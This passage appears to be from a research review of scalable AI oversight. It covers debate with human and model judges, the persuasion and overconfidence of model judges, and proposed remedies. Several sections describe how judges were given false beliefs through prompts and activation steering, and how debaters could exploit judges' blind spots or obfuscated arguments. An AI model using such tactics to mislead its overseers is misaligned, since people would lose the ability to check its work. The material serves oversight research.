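Carro and colleagues conclude that debate can help people oversee AI, but that it would be unwise to assume the same of weaker models. In their data, this contrast seems to depend heavily on the judge's starting accuracy. People corrected 35% of their wrong answers, and four of the five models corrected between 30% and 63% of theirs. Claude and people each lost about one in ten of their right answers. A judge that starts at 85% accuracy and changes its mind at the same rates as people would lose about 4 points, because it has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to correct. The models gave few wrong answers to begin with, so their correction rates are uncertain.

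The researchers think debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and these models probably had most of the facts from their training data. Similarly, in the experiments with critics, a critic that was no better than the judge at classifying answers added little.

The three small open models did worse, though only Gemma-3-4B's drop was significant. It fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8% and Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%.

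Gemma's collapse has more to do with argument order than with stubbornness. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second, which means it sided with the first argument in about 70% of cases. Since each side goes first equally often, a judge that relies on position ends up near 50%, whatever it knew beforehand. Llama had a similar bias, with 83.3% accuracy in one order and 42.4% in the other. Since Llama started at 74.4%, a developer who tested only one order could have concluded that debate either helps Llama or ruins its judgment. Gemma did worse than before in both orders.

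### How to give a model a false belief

The models knew so many of the answers that there were few chances to see a debate correct a mistake, so Carro and colleagues gave them beliefs. They did this mainly with an instruction in the system prompt, the text that sets up a model before the conversation begins. They told the judge to answer from the perspective of someone with a particular general belief, which was true in half the runs and false in the other half, but to revise that belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

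For the open models, the researchers also tried adding a demographic persona to the prompt and changing the model's internal activity directly. The second technique, persona capping, starts from 20 invented characters, such as an astronomer or a sceptic who is afraid of flying. The model answers 50 science questions as each character, using three versions of the description. The average difference between its internal activity in these answers and in its ordinary ones gives a direction v. While the model judges, the procedure adjusts its activity h at several layers:

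h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activity points in the character's direction, and τ is a minimum. If ⟨h, v⟩ is below τ, the procedure adds just enough of v to reach it. Otherwise, it leaves the activity unchanged.

The test of whether a belief had taken hold was how often the judge chose the matching specific statement before the debate. With persona capping alone, the judge chose it in 58% of cases, not far above chance. With the methods that included the instruction, the open models chose it in 76% to 79% of cases, with no significant differences between the methods. The larger models, which received only the instruction, chose it in about 87% of cases.

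### One debate can push judges in opposite directions

The next table gives accuracy before and after debate for the larger models with an instructed belief:

| Judge | Told the true belief | Told the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |

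GPT-5.2 moved further towards whatever it had been told to believe, and both of its changes are significant before correction for multiple tests. Claude moved the same way, but its changes on the debated question are not significant. On related questions it moved further, from 15% to 6% with the false belief and from 89% to 96% with the true one, and both changes are significant before correction. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like people, and their gain in accuracy across both beliefs combined is significant.

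After reading the same debates, GPT-5.2 moved further towards whichever belief it already held, true or false. A strong prior can't explain this. In the odds example, the judge with the 5% prior moved too little, but still towards the truth. GPT-5.2 must have weighed the same arguments differently depending on its belief.

The design of the debates offers one explanation. Each debater had to argue from one of the two general beliefs, so the debater defending the false policy statement kept insisting that supersonic aircraft didn't exist. Before the debate, the judge had to work out which specific statement fitted its belief, and it sometimes got this wrong. The debate made clear which one did, and a judge that was mainly following its instructions would use this to give the answer its role called for.

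Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have found their instructions contradictory, and that some of the results may reflect how models follow instructions more than how they revise beliefs. The experiment is therefore better evidence about models playing a role than about models that actually hold mistaken beliefs.

Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false belief. Both changes are significant before correction. Claude seems to have deferred to the only advocate it heard, who was wrong half the time. Averaging over the two beliefs hides the effects of both protocols, since Claude's average accuracy changed by only a few points in each and neither change is significant.

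Among the small models, Qwen2.5-7B was the most extreme case. When the instruction, persona and capping were combined to give it the false belief, its accuracy fell from 31% to 4% after debate, and it corrected none of its wrong answers. Its confidence rose from 93 to 98.

Keeping only the most confident verdicts from judges like these would mean keeping mostly wrong ones when the judges' prior belief is false. Across the panels of models described below, judges were 4 to 13 points more confident in answers that matched the belief they were instructed to hold. When that belief was true, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.89. When it was false, the AUC was 0.10 to 0.37, where 0.5 is chance and anything lower means that wrong answers tended to get more confidence than right ones.

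### Do more judges help?

Averaging over several judges cancels out some of their individual mistakes. If three judges are each right with probability p and err independently, their majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If three judges vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, this falls to about 35%. A vote strengthens whatever tendency the judges already have, which is a problem if most of them share a false belief.

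Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their human participants into 72 groups of three, with the members of each group having read debates on the same question. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains are significant, and 65.3% is the highest accuracy any protocol achieved with people.

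Most of that gain comes from the debate, since both figures already include the vote. About 59% of people in the three conditions that supplied the groups were right after the debate, and three independent judges with that accuracy would reach 63% by majority vote. Voting therefore added about four points to one person's accuracy. Weighting the votes by confidence led two more of the 72 groups to the right answer.

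Discussion after a debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In one condition, people read the debate and then joined a chat of 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading the debate, which is not a significant gain. After the chat, it was 62.2%, while their average confidence had risen from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person discussed the question with two models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion, but neither gain is significant.

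For the model panels, the researchers told a narrow majority of the judges one belief and the rest the other. Half the panels had a majority with the true belief and half with the false one, so overall accuracy near 50% is mostly a result of the design. Here are the results for panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4:

| Protocol | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
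| Majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| Discussion, individual verdicts | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Discussion until agreement | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |

The only significant change was the drop in accuracy when the judges had to agree. The 4.1% of panels that never reached agreement were counted as wrong, which could account for most of this drop. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change final accuracy in any protocol. More copies of a model with the same false belief will mostly repeat the same error.

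Panels that mixed judges from five different models did better than panels made up of one model. In panels of seven, discussion significantly raised the mixed panels' accuracy, from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the single-model panels' accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which was not a significant change. It isn't clear that model diversity was the reason, because the mixed panels also had demographic personas and took on the instructed beliefs less fully, so more of their judges may have been able to contribute real knowledge.

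### Correct judges in the minority

Discussion among copies of one model mostly favored the majority's answer. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, 25.1% of minority judges changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of minority judges and 5.1% of majority judges changed theirs. Both differences are significant.

Carro and colleagues also found that minority judges with the true belief switched in 29.3% of cases and those with the false belief in 21.1%, even though the first group was slightly more confident. The researchers suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in such panels, which would count against Irving's claim that it's harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the difference isn't significant, with or without an adjustment for confidence (p = .22 and p = .55). The researchers also note that it could have arisen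 because judges with the false belief were more committed to it.

In mixed panels of seven, the pattern reversed. Minority judges gave up the right answer in 11.1% of cases and a wrong one in 27.8%, a significant difference from the single-model panels. In panels of three, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. There is therefore strong evidence that judges follow the majority, but only weak evidence that wrong answers have an advantage of their own.

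### Overconfident model judges

Model judges can be overconfident even when no one has given them a false belief. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on the 350 answer pairs in JudgeBench, each with one correct answer and one that is subtly wrong. They measured confidence in three ways: asking the model to state it as a number, having the model answer ten times and counting how often it gave its most common verdict, and reading the token probability of the verdict.

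Their standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the N verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights it by the number of verdicts nᵢ in the bin:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Suppose a judge gives 80 verdicts at 95% confidence, of which 70% are right, and 20 verdicts at 60%, of which 60% are right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 0, or 20 points. These are some of the results, with accuracy taken from the runs where the model stated its confidence:

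| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated number | ECE, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1 | 7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9% | 57.0 | 67.4 |

Less accurate judges were generally more overconfident. GPT-4o did no better than guessing, and its ECE was 39 points. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence must have been close to 90%. For most of these models, asking ten times made the overconfidence worse, because a judge that repeats the same wrong verdict ten times looks completely certain.

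ECE treats all levels of confidence alike, although a developer will mainly act on the extremes by accepting very confident verdicts and discarding very doubtful ones. Tian and colleagues therefore propose the TH-Score, which looks only at verdicts with a confidence above 90% or below 10%:

TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage of verdicts in these ranges

The score rises when more verdicts fall in these ranges and when more of them are right, and it turns negative if most of them are wrong. The published scores are hard to use, however, because the printed formula gives about twice the values in the paper's tables. Two of the tables also assign the same scores to different models, so accuracy and ECE are safer measures.

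Their remedy is a "fuser", a model that reads the verdicts, stated confidence and explanations of several judges and makes the final decision. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy was 86.3% and ECE was 6.4, compared with 80.0% and 10.8 for a plain majority vote of the judges. Reading the explanations helped here, since Qwen overruled the majority correctly 34 times and wrongly 12 times.

Only four of the twelve fusers beat the majority vote, though. A fuser is a judge that reads other models' explanations, and a weak one can overrule a majority that was right. Tian and colleagues stress that Mistral-Nemo scored 47 points higher as a fuser than as a single judge, but it still reached only 67.4%, well below the majority vote. GPT-4o overruled the majority correctly 6 times and wrongly 112 times.

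### Searching for support

People who know what an AI system has answered may treat that answer as their own prior belief. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) studied this with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. In its first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, then talked to GPT-3.5 and could revise their answers. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. It had correctly answered three of each person's four questions when asked directly beforehand.

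Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's own 75%, so they would have done better by copying its answers. When the model's original answer was wrong, 72 of the 192 participants still got the question right. In 20 of these cases, the model gave the right answer this time. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies, which would be harder with a more consistent model.

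The weight people gave the model can be measured by how much they multiplied the odds of its answer. A source that is right 75% of the time justifies multiplying them by 3. On average, people who only talked to the model multiplied them by about 5, while a second group, who first read the model's arguments for both answers, multiplied them by about 2.9. The second group was more accurate when the model was wrong, according to an analysis that wasn't planned in advance, but its overall accuracy was not significantly better. Its probability estimates were slightly worse overall, because the model was usually right.

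A second study gave people much more opportunity to check GPT-4's answers. It paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They first saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and the answer was again right 75% of the time. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Offering some participants a $15 bonus per correct answer did not prevent this.

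Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. Even a wrong answer can include many true claims. Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written for testing its answer. They did no better than the other participants (73% right, compared with 74%), but experts had judged only about 40% of the questions likely to be useful.

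Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also got 73% right. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen one. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer lowered the others' scores, but it didn't give them much of an advantage.

Hiding the model's answer may not be enough to avoid this bias. Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators can often guess what a capable model would claim. For example, someone checking whether a model is honest about its aims already knows what the model will say, and may be inclined to believe it because the model is competent at other things.

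### Answer what you know and defer on the rest

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, from 2022, seemed more encouraging because people who could consult a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They think many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer, and otherwise went with the model.

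This rule works as long as people know things the model doesn't. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. Together they get 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75, or 82.5%, of the questions right, without the person evaluating any of the model's arguments.

Suppose a better model knows everything the person knows and is right on 95% of the rest. It scores 96.5% alone, and the rule gives the same score, so the person adds nothing. If the person is wrong about one in twenty of the things they think they know, the rule gives 95%, slightly worse than the model alone. The person catches none of the model's errors because those errors are all on questions where the person defers.

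## What helps a weak judge accept good explanations and reject bad ones?

A judge can always catch more errors by accepting fewer answers, but it then rejects more right answers. With explanations, the invented judge from the start of this report rejects 45% of wrong answers and 11% of right ones. If it becomes strict enough to reject 90% of wrong answers, the bell-curve model predicts it will also reject 57% of right ones. To reject 90% of wrong answers and still only 11% of right ones, it would need a d' of about 2.5 instead of 1.1.

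A test that contains only wrong answers can't distinguish these two judges, and a judge that rejects everything would get a perfect score on it. Any remedy therefore needs to be tested on both right and wrong answers. By this standard, the one-sentence instructions that Cai's group added to the judge's prompt achieved little, because the best of them mainly made judges stricter.

### Training a model to hold firm and to give way

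Early work on persuading language models mostly treated persuasion as an attack. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) introduced persuasion-balanced training (PBT), which trains models to accept good corrections as well as resist bad ones.

The training data come from conversations about trivia questions with known answers. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, first answer separately, because otherwise the second tends to copy the first. They then take turns as persuader and listener. The persuader writes several replies, which appeal to logic, to emotion or to its own credibility. The listener writes one reply under an instruction to be accepting and another under an instruction to resist. Each reply starts its own branch of the conversation, which ends when the models agree or after four turns. Every reply then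 gets a score:

score = 1 if the reply's answer is right, otherwise 0, + the scores of all direct follow-ups

In one example, the listener is asked to name the only singer to have recorded three James Bond themes. It has correctly answered Shirley Bassey, and the persuader suggests Paul McCartney. If the listener gives way, the branch ends with a score of 0, but if it insists on Shirley Bassey, it earns one point for that reply and two more for right answers later in the branch. Training makes the model more likely to write the higher-scoring of two such replies. When the listener starts out wrong, giving way usually scores higher. Most pairs favoured resistance, so the researchers dropped some of those to balance them with the pairs that favoured giving way.

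They also trained versions on only one kind of pair. In the test, half the examples challenge a right answer with a wrong one, and half do the reverse. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B:

| Training | Keeps a right answer | Adopts a right answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

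Resist-only training made the model very hard to correct. It also didn't help this model keep its right answers, possibly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. A test with only arguments for false claims would have hidden these problems, because on such a set resist-only training cut the rate at which the model adopted misinformation from 61% to 15%, compared with 23% for balanced training.

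Balanced training helped the smallest model, Mistral-7B, keep more of its right answers (53%, up from 25%) but made it less likely to adopt right answers (59%, down from 66%).

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then had the 70B model discuss trivia questions with an untrained 8B model. Without PBT, the two models' average accuracy after the discussion was about 75% when the small model went first and 69% when the large one did. The model that goes first is also the first to read the other's answer, so when the large model went first, the small one could lower its accuracy. When the 70B model had PBT, the figures were about 75% and 73%. PBT also helped on questions that need several steps of common-sense reasoning, shrinking the gap between the two orders from 5.3 points to 0.8.

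For the 8B model trained with PBT, the probabilities it gave its own answer and the alternative predicted with 96% accuracy whether it would switch answers. How confident the other side sounded made no significant difference. That is useful protection against an assertive tone, but the analysis didn't measure the quality of the arguments. If the model mainly picks whichever answer it already rated more likely, the training will help least on questions where its own probabilities are no guide to the right answer, which are also the questions where it most needs a stronger model's explanations.

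### Writing the criteria first

A developer who can't retrain the judge can change how it works. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, suspected that model judges change their standards depending on which answers they are comparing. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and had judges compare all 15 pairs of answers for each question, in both orders.

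One measure of inconsistency is the share of answer pairs on which the judge gives conflicting verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. Another is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the judge's preferences to form a ranking. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one verdict must be wrong, whatever the correct ranking is. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 judges, gave conflicting verdicts on 25% of pairs when a single model had written all six answers.

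The remedy was to have the judge write its grading criteria once for each question and then apply them to every pair. This reduced the first measure by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%. For example, a 16.1% reduction would lower a judge's rate of conflicting verdicts from 25% to 21%.

Fixed criteria might also keep a persuasive explanation from leading the judge to value whatever the explanation does well, but Feng's group didn't test this. Their result also concerns consistency, which doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that calls every pair a tie is perfectly consistent. Across the 13 models, the more consistent judges did tend to be more accurate (a rank correlation of almost 0.9). But that compares different models, so it doesn't show that making one judge more consistent makes it more accurate.

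More discussion did not make up for a lack of criteria. When copies of the small model Qwen3-4B debated the verdict in different roles, such as critic and scientist, the share of conflicting verdicts rose from 13% to 33% on the easier pairs.

### Correcting the judge's confidence afterwards

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects a judge's stated confidence without changing the judge itself. The judge compares two answers and estimates the probability that people would prefer the first. Its estimates may be well calibrated on average but still favour answers that are long, listed first or from its own model family. Multicalibration requires the estimates to match people's actual preferences within many groups of comparisons at once, such as those where the first answer is longer.

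Suppose a judge gives the first answer 60% whenever it is much longer than the second, but people prefer the first in only 45% of these cases. Correcting the 60% to 45% reverses the verdict, and the judge is now right 55% of the time instead of 45%. If these cases make up a fifth of the total, overall accuracy rises by two points. The paper proves a general version:

accuracy gain ≥ E[ |2f* − 1| × 1(verdict changed) ] − slack

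Here f* is the corrected confidence, the indicator is 1 for changed verdicts and 0 otherwise, and the slack allows for remaining miscalibration. In the example, |2 × 0.45 − 1| is 0.10, and a fifth of that is 0.02, or two percentage points.

A single correction for all cases couldn't raise d'. If every 90% confidence rating becomes 75% and every 60% becomes 55%, the judge is less overconfident but still ranks the cases in the same order, so it discriminates no better. Corrections that differ between groups can change that order and so raise d'.

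The method, called CaLLM, needs human-labelled comparisons to find the groups. It turns both answers in each comparison into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and takes the difference between them. An algorithm then searches these differences, together with the judge's confidence, for regions where the judge is systematically wrong. The developer doesn't have to name the biases in advance.

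The main experiments used Meta's Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on five datasets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons. Accuracy rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average. Log loss, an error measure that penalises confident mistakes most heavily, fell by about 24%. The median reduction in calibration error was 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. On a dataset of about 3,000 comparisons, two simpler remedies dealt with position bias better. Telling the algorithm which biases to look for reduced the remaining error for length by another 32% on average.

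Some of the accuracy gain may have little to do with the judge's biases, because an algorithm with access to embeddings and labels can learn directly what people prefer. The labels also record preferences, which may differ from the truth. If the people who supplied them were persuaded by well-explained errors, the correction will teach the judge to accept those errors too. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* didn't test explainers that deliberately defend wrong answers. Training an explainer against the corrected judge could produce arguments unlike any in the labelled set, and the correction may not work on them.

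### Splitting a claim into parts

Another approach is to make the judge's task easier. In recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into parts, its opponent disputes one part, and they repeat this with the disputed part until the disagreement is small enough for a person to settle. A dispute over a large change to a program might narrow to which version of a library the company runs, and someone can look that up without understanding the program.

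This fails against obfuscated arguments, such as the earlier example that would require factoring a huge number. The opponent knows one part of the argument is false but can't tell which part to dispute.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes what the opponent has to do. The prover argues for an answer, and the estimator only assigns probabilities:

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim is true.
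2. The prover bets that this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to every combination of true and false parts.
4. These imply a new probability for the whole claim. The prover gains if it differs from the earlier one in the direction of the bet, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks one part, and the estimator's probability for that part becomes the next one to test.
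6. In the last round, a human judgement of one small claim takes the place of the new probability.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true and all ten being true a 0% chance. This is consistent with a probability of 0% for the whole claim, so the prover gains nothing. If the prover picks a part to pursue, that part is probably true, and the estimator's 90% is only 10 points too low. Splitting each part into ten more shrinks the error to about 1 point. To earn a large reward, the prover must find a serious mistake in the estimator's probabilities, and it can't do this if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

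The proof shows that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low. An honest prover can earn its reward only under two further conditions. It must be able to answer every part that might come up, and its argument must be stable. Stability means that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

for some modest number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority disappears only if a quarter of these positive studies turn out to be flawed, which gives a ρ of 4. In a chain of ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion.

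The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting, so it falls quickly as ρ grows. With five levels, it is about 1 in 4,000 for the drug argument and 1 in a million for the chain. The estimator must be precise enough to distinguish such a small reward from its own errors. In the proof, the computation allowed for this grows with the square of the precision and exponentially with the number of parts in each split. These are worst-case figures, but they suggest that the protocol suits arguments with few levels, few parts at each level and plenty of independent support.

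The protocol rejects a true claim when the only arguments for it are unstable, because it can't distinguish them from unstable arguments for false claims. A strict judge faces the same trade-off, and the designers chose to err on the side of rejection. They have published no experiments with the protocol. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

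### Counting checks that a person can get wrong

In prover-estimator debate, the final human judgement is correct by definition, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for a judge who makes mistakes. A single explainer defends a fixed claim, and the judge accepts the claim only after enough successful checks, such as the conference organiser's comparisons of randomly chosen requirements with fixed records.

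Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the judge carries out correctly, and c the lowest probability that the judge does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The judge starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ each time the claim passes a check. It rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the rate of false acceptances the judge can tolerate. The paper proves that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however the explainer adapts its answers. If a perfectly reliable judge uses checks that catch false claims half the time, each pass doubles the value. With δ at 5%, the value must reach 20, which takes five passes.

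A judge can use such checks to test a claim that one table of numbers is the product of two others. The judge multiplies both sides by a random list of numbers and compares the results, and a wrong product fails at least half the time. In the paper's example, five of these checks keep false acceptances below 3.3% and accept at least 91% of true claims. With the same total effort, calculating the whole product once gives bounds of 6.2% and 94%, because a person may make a mistake during the longer calculation. These figures depend on assumptions about human reliability. If the full calculation is half as demanding as the paper assumes, its bound on false acceptances falls to 3.4%, which meets the 5% target without splitting up the work.

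The schedule is much harder to certify. If it violates one of 100 requirements, a random check has a 1% chance of finding the conflict. A judge who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need more than 300 checks to pass before certifying the schedule, and a sound schedule's guaranteed chance of passing them all is practically zero. The method therefore works best when a single error affects the result of many possible checks.

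The judge also needs a claim that is definitely true or false, and a check that exposes errors equally well however the explainer replies. The bound on the judge's reliability must hold even if the explainer makes its material confusing. Questions that only ask for clarification may guide the judge, but they don't strengthen the evidence.

In simulations, judges without prescribed checks were sometimes unreliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 freely questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and accepted or rejected its answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted Sonnet's initial answer unchanged in 67% of cases when it was right and 15% when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 25% and 32%, so acceptance was no longer evidence that the answer was right. It was still evidence on that exam for a stronger pair, Gemini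 3.1 Pro questioning GPT-5.5, with figures of 74% and 37%. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge will do well on harder questions because it does well on easier ones. Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out the checks that the proof requires.

### When judges share a blind spot

More checks reduce the problem of random errors, but not of systematic ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a blog post from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes an ideal procedure, which consults people at many points and is impractical to run in full, from a protocol such as debate, which skips most of that procedure's steps. Even a perfect protocol would reproduce the ideal procedure's mistakes. Designers therefore have to deal with systematic error in the procedure itself, for example by choosing when to consult people, how to train them and whether to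 include counterarguments.

Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the same institute, argues in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can deliberately exploit such errors by steering arguments towards the judge's blind spots. As a partial remedy, Voudouris proposes a jury of people, which helps when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated.

The variance formula in *SLMJury* (2026) shows how quickly correlation uses up the benefit. If K judges have equal error rates and the average correlation between their errors is r, they are worth

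K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8, and no number of judges is ever worth more than 2. In the paper's tests of small models, the best of ten three-judge juries was 89.61% accurate, only 0.06 points better than the best single judge.

Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a judge called Jev was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek was the same wrong answer. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the answer key, which would also explain the agreement.

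Repetition can still help when the errors are oversights that vary between attempts. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), one model assessed the steps of a piece of reasoning three times, then combined its assessments. The combined assessment was better than any single one, mainly because recall improved. This makes juries more promising for finding flaws than for removing a bias, unless their members have different knowledge or beliefs, as in the mixed panels that Carro's group tested.

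### Choosing a remedy

Which method to use depends largely on whether the developer has trustworthy labels for questions like those the judge will face. Balanced training and CaLLM have measurably improved accuracy, but both learn from such labels. The two protocols with proofs don't need labelled answers to the questions themselves, but they do need claims that split into parts or checks that a person can handle. Their guarantees haven't been tested in practice.

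| Remedy | What it requires | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced training | Questions with known answers, and a judge whose own sense of what is plausible is informative | Tests with right and wrong persuasion, mostly on trivia |
| Criteria first | A judge that can write sensible criteria | Tests of consistency, without persuasive explainers |
| CaLLM | Many labelled comparisons similar to the new ones | Tests of accuracy in predicting human preferences |
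| Prover-estimator debate | A stable argument, trained debaters and a correct human verdict on one small claim | Mathematical proof |
| Random checks | Known chances that a check exposes an error and that the judge performs it correctly | Mathematical proof, and model simulations that didn't use the required checks |
| Varied juries | Judges whose errors differ | An argued case for human juries in debate, and mixed results with panels of models |
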